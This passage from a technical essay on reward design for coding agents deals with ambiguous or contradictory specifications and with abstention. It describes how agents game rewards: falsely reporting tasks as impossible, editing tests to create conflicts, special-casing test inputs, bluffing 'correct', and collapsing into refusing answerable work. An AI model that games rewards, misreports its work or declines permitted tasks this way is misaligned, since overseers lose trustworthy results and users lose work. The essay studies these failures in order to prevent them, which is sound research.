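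Aggarwal and Hu (2026), in *Spec-Test Coverage Gap*, measured how common such tests are. They flagged a task if two language models both judged that some reasonable, correct fix would fail its tests. They flagged 23 percent of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a subset of SWE-bench that people had already screened for such faults, and 35 percent of the public tasks in SWE-Bench Pro. The 30 best submissions to SWE-bench Verified solved, on average, 31 percent of the flagged tasks and 88 percent of the others. In OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified*, engineers found overly strict tests in 35.5 percent of 138 tasks that the o3 model did not solve consistently.

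Even a test written to enforce the description can accidentally require one reading of it. In *TESTJACK*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) had a language model write extra tests for requirements that a benchmark's own tests don't cover. They kept a test only if the reference solution passed it, then ran it on programs that had already passed the official tests. Two of their case studies come from DeepSWE, a benchmark of 113 tasks that its developers wrote from scratch. In both, every program failed the added test, although none of the programs contradicted the description.

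In one task, log windows in Textual, a library for building text interfaces, should stop jumping to the newest entry once the user has scrolled away. The description introduces a flag, `is_following_end`, without defining it. The flag could be true whenever the view is at the end of the log, or only when automatic scrolling is also switched on. The added test opens an empty log with automatic scrolling off and expects false, as in the reference solution, but all 30 programs returned true.

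The other task adds alerts to Updo, a monitoring tool. A failed target counts as recovered after a set number of successful checks, and the program reports the current count with each decision. The added test requires two successes. After the second, the reference solution resets the counter before reporting, so it reports 0. All seven programs reported 2, the number of successes that triggered the recovery. The description does not specify when to reset the counter.

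If the added Textual test decided the reward, all 30 programs would score zero. Yao and colleagues point out that one sentence and an example would make either description clear. But the agent would then get no practice with open choices, just as it would get none if unclear tasks were filtered out.

To find such cases automatically, Yao and colleagues call a requirement ambiguous if the description does not state it and more than half of the models usually fail to implement it. By this rule, 29 of the 113 DeepSWE tasks have at least one ambiguous requirement. The rule can be wrong because models may all misread a clear sentence or skip an obvious requirement that no test rewards.

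### Testing only what every reading shares

The simplest remedy is to remove checks that a reasonable reading of the specification could fail. DeepSWE's official tests already leave both of these choices unchecked. They check the initial value of the Textual flag only when automatic scrolling is on, and they check Updo's recovery decision but not its counter.

Aggarwal and Hu's judges find the checks to remove by listing everything the tests require. They mark each item as specified, established by convention or existing code, or left open, and for each open item they describe a correct fix that would fail the tests. On 206 tasks of known quality, the two judges together flagged 89 percent of the tasks with overly strict tests and 4 percent of the sound ones. But the judges could not see the project, and nearby code sometimes settles a point that the description leaves open. OpenAI gave its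 investigating agents access to the project for this reason in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an audit of SWE-Bench Pro.

When a language model loosened the flagged tests, 61 percent of 2,186 previously failing patches passed. But loosening can also let wrong programs pass. When Aggarwal and Hu forced the model to loosen tests that neither judge had flagged, 29 percent of the failing patches passed.

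Removing the disputed checks from the duplicates task would leave only tests on lists without repeated values, because the three readings (keep the first copy, keep the last copy, drop every repeated value) all give the same output only on those lists. A function that returns its input unchanged would pass every remaining test.

The builder can test properties instead of exact outputs. The output must contain no value twice, keep the order, and include every value that occurs exactly once in the input. All three readings satisfy these rules, and the unchanged list fails. But property tests alone are a weak check because many other functions also pass, such as one that keeps one copy of each repeated even number and drops repeated odd numbers entirely.

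Shared tests stop penalizing valid choices but, like ordinary tests, do not teach the agent to tell the user about them.

### A test suite for each reading

The builder can reward the agent for disclosing its choice by writing a reference program and a test suite for each reasonable reading. The agent has to declare which reading it followed, and the grader runs the matching suite.

*Pinning Decisions Before Failure* (Mitsui, 2026) shows how to construct the reference programs. Each of its 40 small tasks leaves one decision open and has two reference programs meant to differ only in that decision. For example, a request for the volume of a sphere does not specify what to do with a negative radius. Given a radius of −2, one program raises an error and the other returns −33.51. The two programs must also agree on at least three other inputs, which helps catch accidental differences.

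Such pairs must be built carefully, since only 40 of 125 drafts became finished tasks. For 47 drafts, the model writing them declined to construct an open choice, and in ten others the two programs differed on inputs where they should have agreed. Ordinary test suites are no substitute for these pairs. Three models wrote 600 suites for the finished tasks, and 42.7 percent of the suites had no test that separated the two readings.

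Mitsui records each choice as a "decision pin" made up of the open point, an input on which the two programs differ, and the result that a person chose. In training, the agent could make the choice itself and declare it as an example. The grader would run every reference program on the example's input to see which readings produce the declared output. For the duplicates task, declaring that [2,1,2] becomes [2,1] identifies the reading that keeps the first copy. The grader couldn't identify the agent's reading from an example in which [1,2,3] stays unchanged, because all three readings produce that result.

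The table scores six responses to the duplicates request when there are no visible tests. The credits are only illustrative.

| Declared example | What the program does | Result | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| [2,1,2] becomes [2,1] | keeps the first copy | passes the matching suite | 1 |
| [2,1,2] becomes [1,2] | keeps the last copy | passes the matching suite | 1 |
| none | keeps the first copy | passes one suite, but the choice is silent | 0.5 |
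| [1,2,3] stays [1,2,3] | keeps the first copy | passes one suite, but the example fits every reading | 0.5 |
| [2,1,2] becomes [2,1] | drops every repeated value | fails the matching suite | 0 |
| [1,2,2,3] becomes [3,2,1] | sorts from high to low | follows a reading that "keeping the order" rules out | 0 |

Suppose the original hidden tests require keeping the first copy. In a group of eight answers, four keep the first copy without stating that choice, and four keep the last copy and state it. Under GRPO, the original tests would give the silent answers an advantage of +1 and the declared ones −1. With the credits in the table, the silent answers get −1 and the declared ones +1.

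An example that matches no reference program may reflect an interpretation the builder overlooked, so the grader should not automatically give it zero. The grader can check the declared output against each requirement, such as "keeping the order" in the last row, and set aside the cases it cannot decide.

Mitsui's results also show why each suite needs several inputs. Mitsui used pins to classify 703 independently written programs, and the results agreed with those from the benchmark's own test inputs on 96 to 97 percent of the programs. The 24 disagreements came from three tasks. In one, a reference program had a bug. In another, some programs followed a third convention that matched one of the expected readings on a single input. In the last, a pin counted an accidental crash as a deliberately raised error.

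No published study appears to have trained a coding agent with a separate test suite for each declared reading of the specification. Mitsui tested whether models follow recorded decisions but did not train any, so this reward design is unproven.

The closest reward that researchers have used in training is in Saparina and Lapata (2025), *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests*. They trained Qwen3 4B to list the possible meanings of a request, each with its own answer. In their database tasks, a request for "horror films and thrillers with a 20M budget" has two meanings, because the budget may apply to both genres or only to thrillers. A program runs the model's queries and compares the results with those of the accepted queries. The reward depends on whether the request is ambiguous:

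ambiguous request: accepted answers found ÷ all accepted answers

clear request: correct answers given ÷ all answers given

The model found every accepted answer for 3.8 percent of the ambiguous requests before training and 74.1 percent after. On clear requests, its accuracy rose from 18.8 to 74.7 percent. It also improved on a database benchmark it had not trained on, where it found every accepted answer for 49.1 percent of requests, up from 9.3 percent.

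Saparina and Lapata rewarded the model only for its answers, not for its descriptions of each meaning. In a sample of 30 database requests, annotators judged that 91.7 percent of the descriptions matched their queries, but some descriptions only paraphrased the request, and some queries did not follow the meaning described. The results suggest that checking answers against several accepted readings can teach a model to notice when a request leaves a choice open, but they don't show that it would learn to pick one sensible reading and build on it. A coding agent has to do that when writing every version would take too long.

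### Grading the reason for not answering

An impossible task has no correct program to test, so the reward has to depend on the agent's explanation. In *Abstain-R1*, Liang, Zhai and Kang (2026) trained a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, to answer "I don't know" and explain why when a question has no answer. One example is a question about the value of x² + y in which y is never defined.

Liang and colleagues first trained the model on about 4,600 worked examples, then used GRPO on mathematics problems, about 30 percent of them unanswerable. They did not train it on code. They also excluded questions with unclear meanings, so the method fits conflict reports and missing prerequisites better than ambiguous requests.

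Every response earns 1 point for the required format. The rest of the reward depends on the question:

| Question | Response | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Answerable | correct answer | 1 |
| Answerable | wrong answer | 0 |
| Answerable | "I don't know" | −1 |
| Unanswerable | any answer | 0 |
| Unanswerable | "I don't know" with a wrong explanation or none | 0.3 |
| Unanswerable | "I don't know" with a correct explanation | 1 |

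During training, a second small model, the verifier, compares each explanation with a reference explanation. For the final evaluation, Liang and colleagues used a stronger judge, o4-mini. The next table shows the results on their test set of about 2,900 questions, as percentages of the answerable or unanswerable questions.

| Model | Answerable: correct | Answerable: "I don't know" | Unanswerable: "I don't know" | Unanswerable: "I don't know" with a correct explanation |
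|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original Qwen2.5-3B | 48.8 | 18.8 | 9.4 | 0.6 |
| Worked examples only | 55.4 | 17.3 | 51.9 | 37.0 |
| GRPO only | 53.3 | 12.5 | 65.1 | 8.5 |
| Abstain-R1 (both) | 57.2 | 20.4 | 68.1 | 55.1 |
| Both, without the reward for explanations | 55.9 | 17.2 | 64.5 | 50.2 |
| Both, without the −1 penalty | 46.1 | 36.2 | 82.4 | 63.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1, for comparison | 78.6 | 8.5 | 52.2 | 46.5 |

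Abstain-R1 explained unanswerable questions correctly more often than the much larger DeepSeek-R1. The worked examples mattered a great deal, because with GRPO alone the model learned to answer "I don't know" but gave a correct explanation in only 13 percent of those responses. A reward cannot reinforce good explanations if the model almost never writes them, and the 0.3 reward for a bare "I don't know" was much easier to earn.

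The reward for explanations had a modest effect. When the model answered "I don't know" to an unanswerable question, its explanation was correct 81 percent of the time with that reward and 78 percent without it. The −1 penalty had a larger effect. The model answered "I don't know" to 20.4 percent of answerable questions with the penalty and 36.2 percent without it.

The verifier's mistakes may help explain the modest effect. On 174 explanations for the mathematics problems, it rejected 94 of the 153 that o4-mini accepted and accepted 2 of the 21 that o4-mini rejected. At those rates, a correct explanation receives an average reward of 0.57 and an incorrect one 0.37, a difference of 0.2 instead of 0.7.

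Liang and colleagues describe the verifier as conservative, but it was less conservative outside the training data. On 821 explanations from the broader test set, it rejected 147 of the 642 that o4-mini accepted and accepted 62 of the 179 that o4-mini rejected. Anyone applying this method to code should therefore measure both kinds of error again, preferably against human judgements, because o4-mini makes mistakes too.

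### Matching a conflict report to the known conflict

Conflict reports can be easier to grade than free-form explanations, because whoever plants a contradiction knows exactly what clashes. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) describes 20 small impossible tasks. In one, a function that recognises palindromes must ignore case and punctuation, but one of its five tests expects it to reject "A man, a plan, a canal: Panama".

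For each planted conflict, the builder can record the requirement, the test, the input and the two incompatible results. The agent's report should contain the same four items, with the requirement quoted word for word. A program can check that the quotation appears in the original specification and that the named test and input match the record. A language model then only has to judge whether the quoted sentence is equivalent to the recorded requirement.

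The quotation also helps separate contradictions from open choices. *TestSuiteBench* (2026) requires a language model that judges faulty tests to quote the relevant sentence from the specification before blaming a test, and to classify the specification as underspecified if no sentence covers the disputed behaviour. An agent should likewise quote the specification when it reports a contradiction, and treat the behaviour as an open choice if no sentence covers it.

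For the duplicates task with a test that expects [3,2,1], reports might earn these illustrative credits:

| Report | Credit | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| "This task is impossible." | 0.1 | identifies no conflict |
| "`test_order` is wrong." | 0.3 | names only one side |
| "`test_order` conflicts with removing duplicates." | 0.3 | names the wrong requirement, since [3,2,1] has no duplicates |
| "For [1,2,2,3], `test_order` expects [3,2,1], but 'keeping the order' puts 1 before 3." | 1 | names both sides and shows the clash |

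A bare "impossible" should earn little reward because the user cannot act on it and the agent can say it without reading the task. If half the training tasks are impossible, an agent that always answers "impossible" will be right half the time. Guessing which requirement conflicts with which test is much harder, since four requirements and five tests make 20 possible pairs and a random guess is right 5 percent of the time. *Learning the Boundary of Solvability* (2025) describes a reward for marking an unsolvable problem with a tag. A tag is easy to check, but it does not show that the model found why the problem is unsolvable.

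A report that does not match the record may still be right, because a specification can contain more than one conflict. To verify such a report, the grader can run its check for the quoted requirement on the output the test expects, or accept a SpecGuard certificate as evidence if the certificate's formal version of the specification is faithful. If the report names a missing item instead of a conflict, the grader can confirm that the item does not exist.

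The agent's actions must also agree with its report. *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information* (2026) describes a consistency reward that requires a model's final response to match its stated judgement about whether the question is answerable. In a coding task, an agent that reports a conflict and then edits the test to make it pass should get no credit for the report.

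### How agents could game these rewards

If every valid reading earns the same reward, training favours the one that is easiest to implement. Suppose 70 percent of users want a reading that the agent implements correctly 60 percent of the time, and the other 30 percent want one that it implements correctly 95 percent of the time. With equal credit, the less popular reading has the higher expected reward, 0.95 against 0.60. If the builder multiplies the credit by the share of users who want each reading, the popular one has the higher expected reward, 0.42 against 0.285. The builder could estimate these shares by asking several developers. It also helps to leave out contrived readings, as Mitsui did when reviewing drafts.

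An agent could declare dozens of assumptions in the hope that one matches the record, leaving the user to search for the one that matters. The grader can limit the number of declarations, give no credit for those that do not separate reasonable readings, and reject any that give two outputs for the same input. Saparina and Lapata's reward for clear requests discourages extra answers by dividing by their number. It worked well on database queries but not on questions about a text, where the share of correct answers to clear questions rose only from 40.6 to 40.7 percent. For those questions, the training reward measured word overlap instead of comparing program results, which may have made unnecessary answers harder to penalize.

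If the agent can see which hidden test suite its program passes, it can declare the matching reading of the specification without having considered the choice. The grader should therefore hide those results until the agent has submitted both its program and its declaration. Making the agent commit to a reading before it starts coding would be too strict, because a visible test or a nearby function may give it a good reason to change its mind. Even without the hidden results, an agent can run its finished program and describe what it does. That is acceptable if the behaviour fits a reasonable reading, since the user still learns about the choice, but the agent should not be able to excuse a bug by calling it an assumption.

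An agent can avoid a hard task by reporting a false conflict. Abstain-R1's −1 penalty addresses the same kind of avoidance, and a builder of coding tasks can also disprove a false report with a reference program that satisfies the description and passes all the visible tests. The training set should include tasks that only look contradictory, such as the duplicates task with a test that expects [1,3]. An agent could also edit a test or document to create a real conflict and then report it, so the grader should compare each quotation with an untouched copy of the files.

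## Setting the payoffs so that no single response always wins

If one response earns the most on average across a training set, an agent can learn to give it without reading the specification. The training set therefore needs tasks of every kind, and rewards that make a different response best for each kind.

### A payoff table

Suppose the agent writes a correct program 60 percent of the time when one exists. A builder could set these illustrative rewards:

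- A program that passes its tests earns 1, and one that fails earns 0.
- Each question costs 0.1, and so does stating an assumption when there is no choice to make.
- A working program that makes a choice without mentioning it earns 0.5, or 0 if a wrong choice would be hard to undo.
- A working program with a stated assumption earns 1, or 0.5 if a wrong choice would be hard to undo, because the user reads the note too late.
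- A correct conflict report earns 1, and a false one loses 0.5.

The table gives the average reward for each response. Underspecified tasks have two rows because the best response depends on how much harm a wrong choice would do.

| Kind of task | Program without comment | Question, then program | Program with a stated assumption | Conflict report | Best response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | program without comment |
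| Underspecified, mistake easy to correct | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.6 | −0.5 | stated assumption |
| Underspecified, mistake hard to undo | 0 | 0.5 | 0.3 | −0.5 | question |
| Contradictory | 0 | −0.1 | 0 | 1 | conflict report |

If each row has the same number of tasks, an agent that always asks a question averages 0.35, and so does one that always states an assumption. An agent that picks the best response for each task averages 0.68.

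Small changes to these numbers can remove the agent's reason to choose a particular response. If questions had no penalty, asking would earn 0.6 on complete tasks, the same as writing the program straight away, so the agent could ask every time without lowering its score. If a working program earned full credit whether or not the agent mentioned its choice, the agent would gain nothing by telling the user.

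The mix of tasks matters too. If nine tasks in ten are complete and the other rows share the rest equally, an agent that never comments averages 0.55 and one that always responds correctly averages 0.61. The difference in overall reward is easy to miss, so the trainer should track each kind of task separately.

### Why a flat bonus teaches agents to give up

A builder who wants more conflict reports might give a reward of 0.4 for any message that calls a task impossible. If a task has a complete specification and the agent solves it 60 percent of the time, the agent still gets more reward on average by writing the program. If it solves the task only 20 percent of the time, it gets twice as much on average by falsely reporting that the task is impossible.

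Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026) showed this effect in *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* by training a small network on solvable mazes. Reaching the goal earned 1, hitting a wall or running out of time earned 0, and walking to a nearby safe square earned a fixed smaller reward. When the safe square earned 0.4, GRPO and a similar method, RLOO, soon produced networks that went there every time. RLOO did the same at every tested reward of 0.3 or more. At 0.1 the network stopped using the safe square, and at 0.2 it kept solving some mazes but soon stopped improving. The researchers found that RLOO could learn a useful policy when the reward for the safe square was below the network's current success rate.

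Verifying each conflict report stops agents from earning the bonus on solvable tasks. But an agent that has failed ten times on a hard but solvable task also needs an honest way to stop, and a conflict report would be false. *Learning the Boundary of Solvability* handles this with two tags, one for problems that have no solution and one for problems beyond the model's ability. The first tag gives a reward of 1 if it is right and a penalty of 0.5 if the problem is solvable. The reward for the second depends on how often the model solves that problem in training. It is positive when the success rate is below a chosen target and negative when the rate is above it.

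With this reward, Qwen3-4B's detection of unsolvable problems rose from 38.8 to 87.5 percent, and its accuracy on solvable ones rose from 43.4 to 69.4 percent. The detection figure comes mostly from program-generated puzzles. On competition mathematics, detection reached only 40.4 percent. After training, the smaller Qwen3-1.7B solved none of the solvable easy mazes but correctly labelled 95.2 percent of the unsolvable ones. A model that called every maze unsolvable would have similar scores, so a detection rate means little without the rate at which the model labels solvable problems unsolvable.

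The training set also needs both kinds of problem. When the researchers kept the penalty for false reports but removed the unsolvable problems, the model stopped refusing altogether.

### The threshold for reporting a conflict

An agent is often unsure whether a task is impossible or it has simply not found the answer. The following quantities determine whether a report or a program has the higher expected reward:

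- q is the agent's belief that the task is impossible.
- p is its chance of writing a correct program if the task is solvable.
- b is the pay for a correct report.
- d is the penalty for a false report.
- h is the chance that the reward pays for an illegitimate pass on an impossible task, for example when a program recognises the test's input and returns the expected value.

A correct program and a paid illegitimate pass both earn 1, so the expected rewards are:

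report: q × b − (1 − q) × d

program: (1 − q) × p + q × h

Reporting is better when the first is larger than the second. Collecting the terms in q gives:

q × (b − h + p + d) > p + d

If b is greater than h, dividing both sides gives the threshold:

q > (p + d) ÷ (b − h + p + d)

If b is not greater than h, the threshold is 1 or more, so reporting is never worthwhile, however sure the agent is. The table uses b = 1.

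| p | d | h | Reporting pays when q exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0 | 0 | 0.38 |
| 0.6 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.52 |
| 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.69 |
| 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.76 | 0.82 |
| 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0.09 |
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.38 |

The value 0.76 is the share of ImpossibleBench's one-off SWE-bench tasks that GPT-5 passed. If a reward credited all those passes, an agent that cheats as often would need to be 82 percent sure before a report was worthwhile. Making illegitimate passes harder lowers this threshold without making false reports more attractive.

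When p is 0.1 and false reports carry no penalty, an agent should report a conflict if it thinks there is more than a 9 percent chance of one. This is a milder form of the flat-bonus problem. A fixed penalty raises the threshold, but the threshold still falls as tasks get harder. A builder who can estimate p for each task could hold the threshold at 0.52 by setting the penalty d to 1.1 − p, which penalizes false reports more on harder tasks.

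Grading errors also change the threshold, because b is the average reward for a correct report. With the verifier in *Abstain-R1*, a correct explanation received about 0.57, which would raise the threshold from 0.52 to 0.66.

### Adding a question

Asking a question can be worth the penalty when the agent is unsure whether there is a conflict. In the duplicates task with the test that expects [3,2,1], it could ask whether "keeping the order" means the original order. If the user says yes, the agent should report the conflict, but if the user meant descending order, it can write the program.

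Let c be the penalty for asking a question and s the chance that the answer settles whether the specification is ambiguous or impossible. If it doesn't, the agent keeps its original belief. Asking is better than writing the program straight away when q is above c ÷ (s × (b − h)), and better than reporting straight away when q is below 1 − c ÷ (s × (p + d)).

With c = 0.1, b = 1, p = 0.6, d = 0.5 and h = 0, asking is the best choice for any q between 0.10 and 0.91 if the answer always settles the matter. If only half of the answers settle it, the range shrinks to between 0.20 and 0.82, and if fewer than about 19 percent do, asking is never the best choice. A simulated user who always knows the answer therefore trains an agent to ask in nearly every doubtful case. If the reward doesn't penalize good extra questions, as in CLARITI, the agent has no incentive to stop asking.

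### When tasks labelled impossible are only underspecified

The threshold is correct only if the labels are, but 51 of Biyani and Dvijotham's 349 altered tasks are ambiguous rather than impossible. If a trainer labels such a task impossible, the reward function gives credit for a conflict report and none for a valid program. In a GRPO group with two conflict reports and six valid programs, the reports get an advantage of about +1.73 and the programs about −0.58.

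The damage depends on how many similar tasks have the right label, because the agent cannot see the labels and has to treat them all alike. Let w be the share of tasks with this kind of open choice that the trainer has wrongly labelled impossible. A report earns w × b − (1 − w) × d on average, and a program with a stated assumption earns (1 − w) × p. Reporting is better when:

w > (p + d) ÷ (b + p + d)

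With the earlier numbers, the agent learns to report open choices as conflicts if more than 52 percent of these tasks have the wrong label. A builder who included all 51 mislabelled tasks would need at least 47 similar, correctly labelled tasks to prevent this. Builders who create contradictions by altering tests may have no such correctly labelled tasks.

Requiring each report to quote the violated requirement reduces the damage. If a report without a valid quotation earns 0.3, reporting becomes the better choice only when 79 percent of the labels are wrong, and 14 correctly labelled tasks are enough.

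The trainer can also use the agent's programs to find wrong labels. If a program passes all the visible tests on a supposedly impossible task, someone should check it against the description to determine whether the agent cheated or the label is wrong.

Labelling a task complete when it contains a real conflict has the opposite effect, because an accurate report then loses 0.5. The grader should check the reported conflict before applying the penalty.

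### A race between honest and dishonest answers

Training may not lead the agent to the response with the highest expected reward, because the agent starts with habits and its success at each response changes as it learns. Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) studied this in *Honesty Is a Race*, using a setup that rewards one answer only if it passes a check and rewards the other without checking it.

In one coding experiment, a model has to judge whether a Python function is correct. If it answers "buggy", it must give an input on which the function fails, and a program checks this counterexample. If it answers "correct", it receives the reward without a check, so bluffing that a buggy function is correct always earns the reward.

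Let v be the share of the model's counterexamples that the checker accepts, r the reward for an accepted counterexample, and u the reward for answering "correct". On a buggy function, looking for a counterexample yields v × r on average, while bluffing by answering "correct" yields u. Looking for a counterexample is therefore the better choice when the payoff ratio, v × r ÷ u, is above 1. One of the models, a fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder with 3 billion parameters, starts with v = 0.735, so with u = 0.3, r has to be above 0.41.

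Correct functions complicate this comparison. On those, "correct" is the right answer, and training the model to say it there also makes it say "correct" about buggy functions. Bottman and Oblomkov call this extra pull κ (kappa) and derive the condition under which a GRPO step makes the model more honest:

v × r ÷ u > 1 + κ

Here v gives more weight to functions on which the model still gives both verdicts. The derivation holds approximately for small steps. The pull is strong at the start and fades as the model comes to answer "correct" for nearly all correct functions, because a group of identical answers with equal rewards provides no learning signal in GRPO.

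The table shows single runs of the Qwen model. Before training, the model correctly labeled 66 percent of buggy functions and 80 percent of correct ones.

| Payoff ratio at the start | Buggy functions called buggy, step 10 (%) | Buggy functions called buggy, step 100 (%) | Correct functions called correct, step 100 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 22 | 0 | 100 |
| 1.25 | 26 | 39 | 97 |
| 2.0 | 51 | 74 | 79 |
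| 3.0 | 87 | 93 | 45 |

At a ratio of 1.25, the model labeled none of the buggy functions as buggy at steps 30 and 40, then began to recover. Someone who stopped the run at step 40 would have concluded that the reward had failed. The researchers also trained the model at this ratio on buggy functions alone, which removes κ. The dip disappeared, but by step 30 that model labeled every function as buggy.

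Rewarding bug reports too heavily also does harm. At a ratio of 3, the Qwen model recognized only 45 percent of correct functions as correct, and Phi-3.5-mini recognized 52 percent. At a ratio of 2, both models did about as well on correct functions as before training. Bottman and Oblomkov had calculated from measurements on the starting models that the harm would begin at a ratio of about 2.2.

#### Why the checker matters

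When the ratio is below 1, bluffing earns more reward at first, but the model can still become honest if its counterexamples improve before it stops offering them. The researchers call this a race and tested it on a logic task in which the model decides whether a conclusion follows from a set of rules. The model has to support a "no" by listing everything that does follow, whereas a "yes" earns reward without support.

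At a ratio of 0.95, honesty fell sharply in four runs with a checker but then recovered, and after 160 steps the models gave the honest "no" in 68 to 85 percent of the cases that required it. Four other runs rewarded a "no" at random, with the same average reward at the start, and all ended with at most 1 percent honest answers. The random reward did not favor better evidence.

The collapsed models could still tell the cases apart. A simple classifier, fitted to the model's internal activations before training, still ranked "yes" cases above "no" cases with 92 to 99 percent reliability after the collapse. So a model that stops reporting a problem may still detect it.

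#### Starting generous, then cutting

Because of the race, the reward for checked evidence should probably start high and fall later. The trainer starts with a reward that puts the ratio above 1, lets v rise, and lowers the reward once the ratio, recalculated with the new v and the lower reward, is also above 1.

On a harder version of the logic task, models trained from the start at a ratio of 0.92 fell to between 4 and 15 percent honest answers and ended at 20 to 47 percent. The researchers then used a model that they had first trained with rewards only for valid evidence. This first phase raised v from 0.66 to 0.77, which brought the ratio to 1.07 with the same rewards. In three runs, the model never fell below 67 percent honest answers and ended at 78 to 82 percent. All three runs started from the same pretrained copy, so they show less about how results vary between first phases.

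#### How this differs from conflict reports

A conflict report resembles a counterexample, because a program can check it against the planted conflict. An illegitimate pass resembles the bluff. By this analogy, v is the share of reports that name the real conflict, r corresponds to b, and u corresponds to h. If only half of the agent's reports name the right conflict and a correct one earns 1, the agent can keep reporting conflicts only if cheating earns less than 0.5 on average. Complete tasks, where writing a program is right, could also pull the agent toward writing programs and cause an early dip here too.

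But a coding agent chooses among four responses and may switch to another after hours of work, whereas the models in the experiments gave a verdict in their first few words. Tests check the agent's programs on complete tasks, while the models were rewarded for the word "correct" without having to write a program that passed. An agent's attempt to cheat can also fail. The models had 1.5 to 3.8 billion parameters and trained for at most 200 steps, and each ratio on the coding task was run only once per model.

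The researchers also left out GRPO's usual division by the standard deviation. They calculated that including it would lower the break-even ratio on the easier logic task from about 1 to 0.77, but they didn't test this by training a model. The exact thresholds therefore probably won't transfer to other setups. The dip and the harm from setting a reward too high are still reasons to measure every kind of task throughout training.

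### Responses the agent never tries

GRPO raises or lowers the probability of answers the model has sampled. If a model reports a conflict in one answer out of 1,000, a group of eight answers contains a report only 0.8 percent of the time, or about once in every 125 contradictory tasks. If the model never reports a conflict, the reward for reports has no effect.

A larger bonus does not solve this, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. When one report gets a reward and the other seven answers get zero, the report's advantage is about +2.65 whether the reward is 0.1 or 10.

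In an extreme example from *Toward Honest Language Models for Deductive Reasoning*, Liu, Dhole and colleagues (2025) trained three small models on word problems about the prices of dishes. Half the problems lacked a fact needed for the answer. Before training, the models solved less than 1 percent of the answerable problems. After GRPO, all three answered "Unknown" to everything, so they scored 100 percent on the unanswerable problems and zero on the others. The models had almost never sampled a correct solution, but "Unknown" was easy to find and right half the time.

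The researchers then added a correct worked solution to every group, as if the model had written it. With this change, Qwen3-1.7B reached 99.3 percent on both kinds of problem. Two other models improved less, to 39 and 23 percent on the answerable problems. Training on easier problems first also worked for two of the three models.

The builder of a contradictory coding task can add a report of the planted conflict to the group. For an underspecified task, the builder could add a working program with a stated assumption. Training on worked examples before reinforcement learning, as Abstain-R1 does, serves the same purpose.

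### How training ends up with one response

Training that rewards only correct answers tends to stop models from declining to answer. Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, found that it could cut refusals on unanswerable mathematics problems by more than 80 percent. Making 10 percent of the training problems unanswerable restored much of the refusal behaviour, with little loss of accuracy on solvable problems.

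Rewarding a model for declining can cause the opposite problem, making it decline too often. Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *KARL*, saw both problems when they trained Llama-3.1-8B on factual questions. The table gives percentages of answers.

| Training reward | Correct | Declined | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 38.7 | 6.0 | 55.3 |
| 1 for correct, 0 for anything else | 56.3 | 0.0 | 43.7 |
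| 1 for correct, 0 for declining, −1 for wrong | 34.9 | 53.6 | 11.5 |
| KARL | 42.7 | 40.6 | 16.7 |

With the three-level reward, Qwen2.5-7B declined 83 percent of the questions. Gao and colleagues trace this to groups that contain only wrong answers and refusals, which are common early in training. In these groups, declining always has the higher advantage, so the model learns to decline before it learns to answer.

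KARL rewards declining only when no answer in the group is correct, and it mixes in the simple correct-or-not reward during a first stage. The rule for declining suits questions that a model doesn't know the answer to. It would be wrong for conflict reports, because every answer in a group can also fail when a task is hard but possible.

The three-level reward does not always cause a collapse. *TruthRL* (2025) used the same values and reported that refusals increased on one group of questions and decreased on another. The outcome seems to depend on how often the model is right.

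Chen and Li (2026), in *Decoupling Solving from Abstention*, calculate the break-even point between answering and not answering. If a wrong answer carries a penalty of λ and not answering carries none, GRPO without the division by the standard deviation favours not answering when the share of submitted answers that are correct is below λ ÷ (1 + λ). This threshold is 50 percent for a penalty of 1 and 20 percent for a penalty of 0.25.

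A model below this point may improve if it keeps trying, but the penalty makes it try less. Chen and Li studied this in a simple mathematical model with a penalty of 1 and a starting accuracy of 20 percent. They found that learning recovers only if the model starts by attempting more than 36 percent of the problems. If it starts by attempting 25 percent, it eventually stops attempting any, and its accuracy stalls at about 31 percent.

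An experiment by Bottman and Oblomkov on school mathematics problems fits this account. The starting model was right 70 percent of the time, which puts the break-even penalty at 2.34. With a penalty four times as high, the trained model answered "I don't know" to at least 99 percent of held-out problems, including every one it had previously solved in all eight tries. With a penalty only 25 percent above break-even, it answered 94 percent of the problems because its accuracy rose soon enough to make answering the better choice.

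#### A collapse that looks like progress

*Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (Che, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) shows that a model's average reward can rise while it collapses into declining every question. If the model gets most of its training questions wrong and loses points for each wrong answer, declining them all raises its average to zero.

In experiments with Qwen2.5-1.5B, the model's typical probability of answering a held-out question it knew fell from 1.000 to 0.008 or less within ten training steps. When the researchers forced the model to answer, it was still right 94 to 97 percent of the time. The hard questions in the training set had made it less likely to answer any question. The collapse did not occur when the researchers removed the reward signal from those questions alone.

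Common safeguards did not stop this. The term that keeps a model close to its reference version lost its effect as the probability of answering approached zero. Discarding groups with identical rewards, a common way to save computation, does not help either, according to their analysis. GRPO also divides by the standard deviation, which makes any penalty for a wrong answer act like a penalty of 1 once answers are rare. The model then learns to answer when it is more than 50 percent sure, whatever threshold the builder chose.

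#### Ways to prevent it

Arora and colleagues change the quantity that training maximises. With c now standing for the reward for giving up safely, it becomes:

(1 − c) × log(chance of success) + c × log(1 − chance of error)

The logarithm falls steeply as the chance of success approaches zero, so the push towards success stays strong even when the model usually gives up. On competition mathematics with c = 0.8, the model trained this way gave wrong answers 8.9 percent of the time, compared with 79.1 percent for the ordinarily trained model, and its success rate was only 3.1 percentage points lower. But the method has nothing to reinforce when no answer in a group succeeds, so it doesn't help with responses that the agent never samples.

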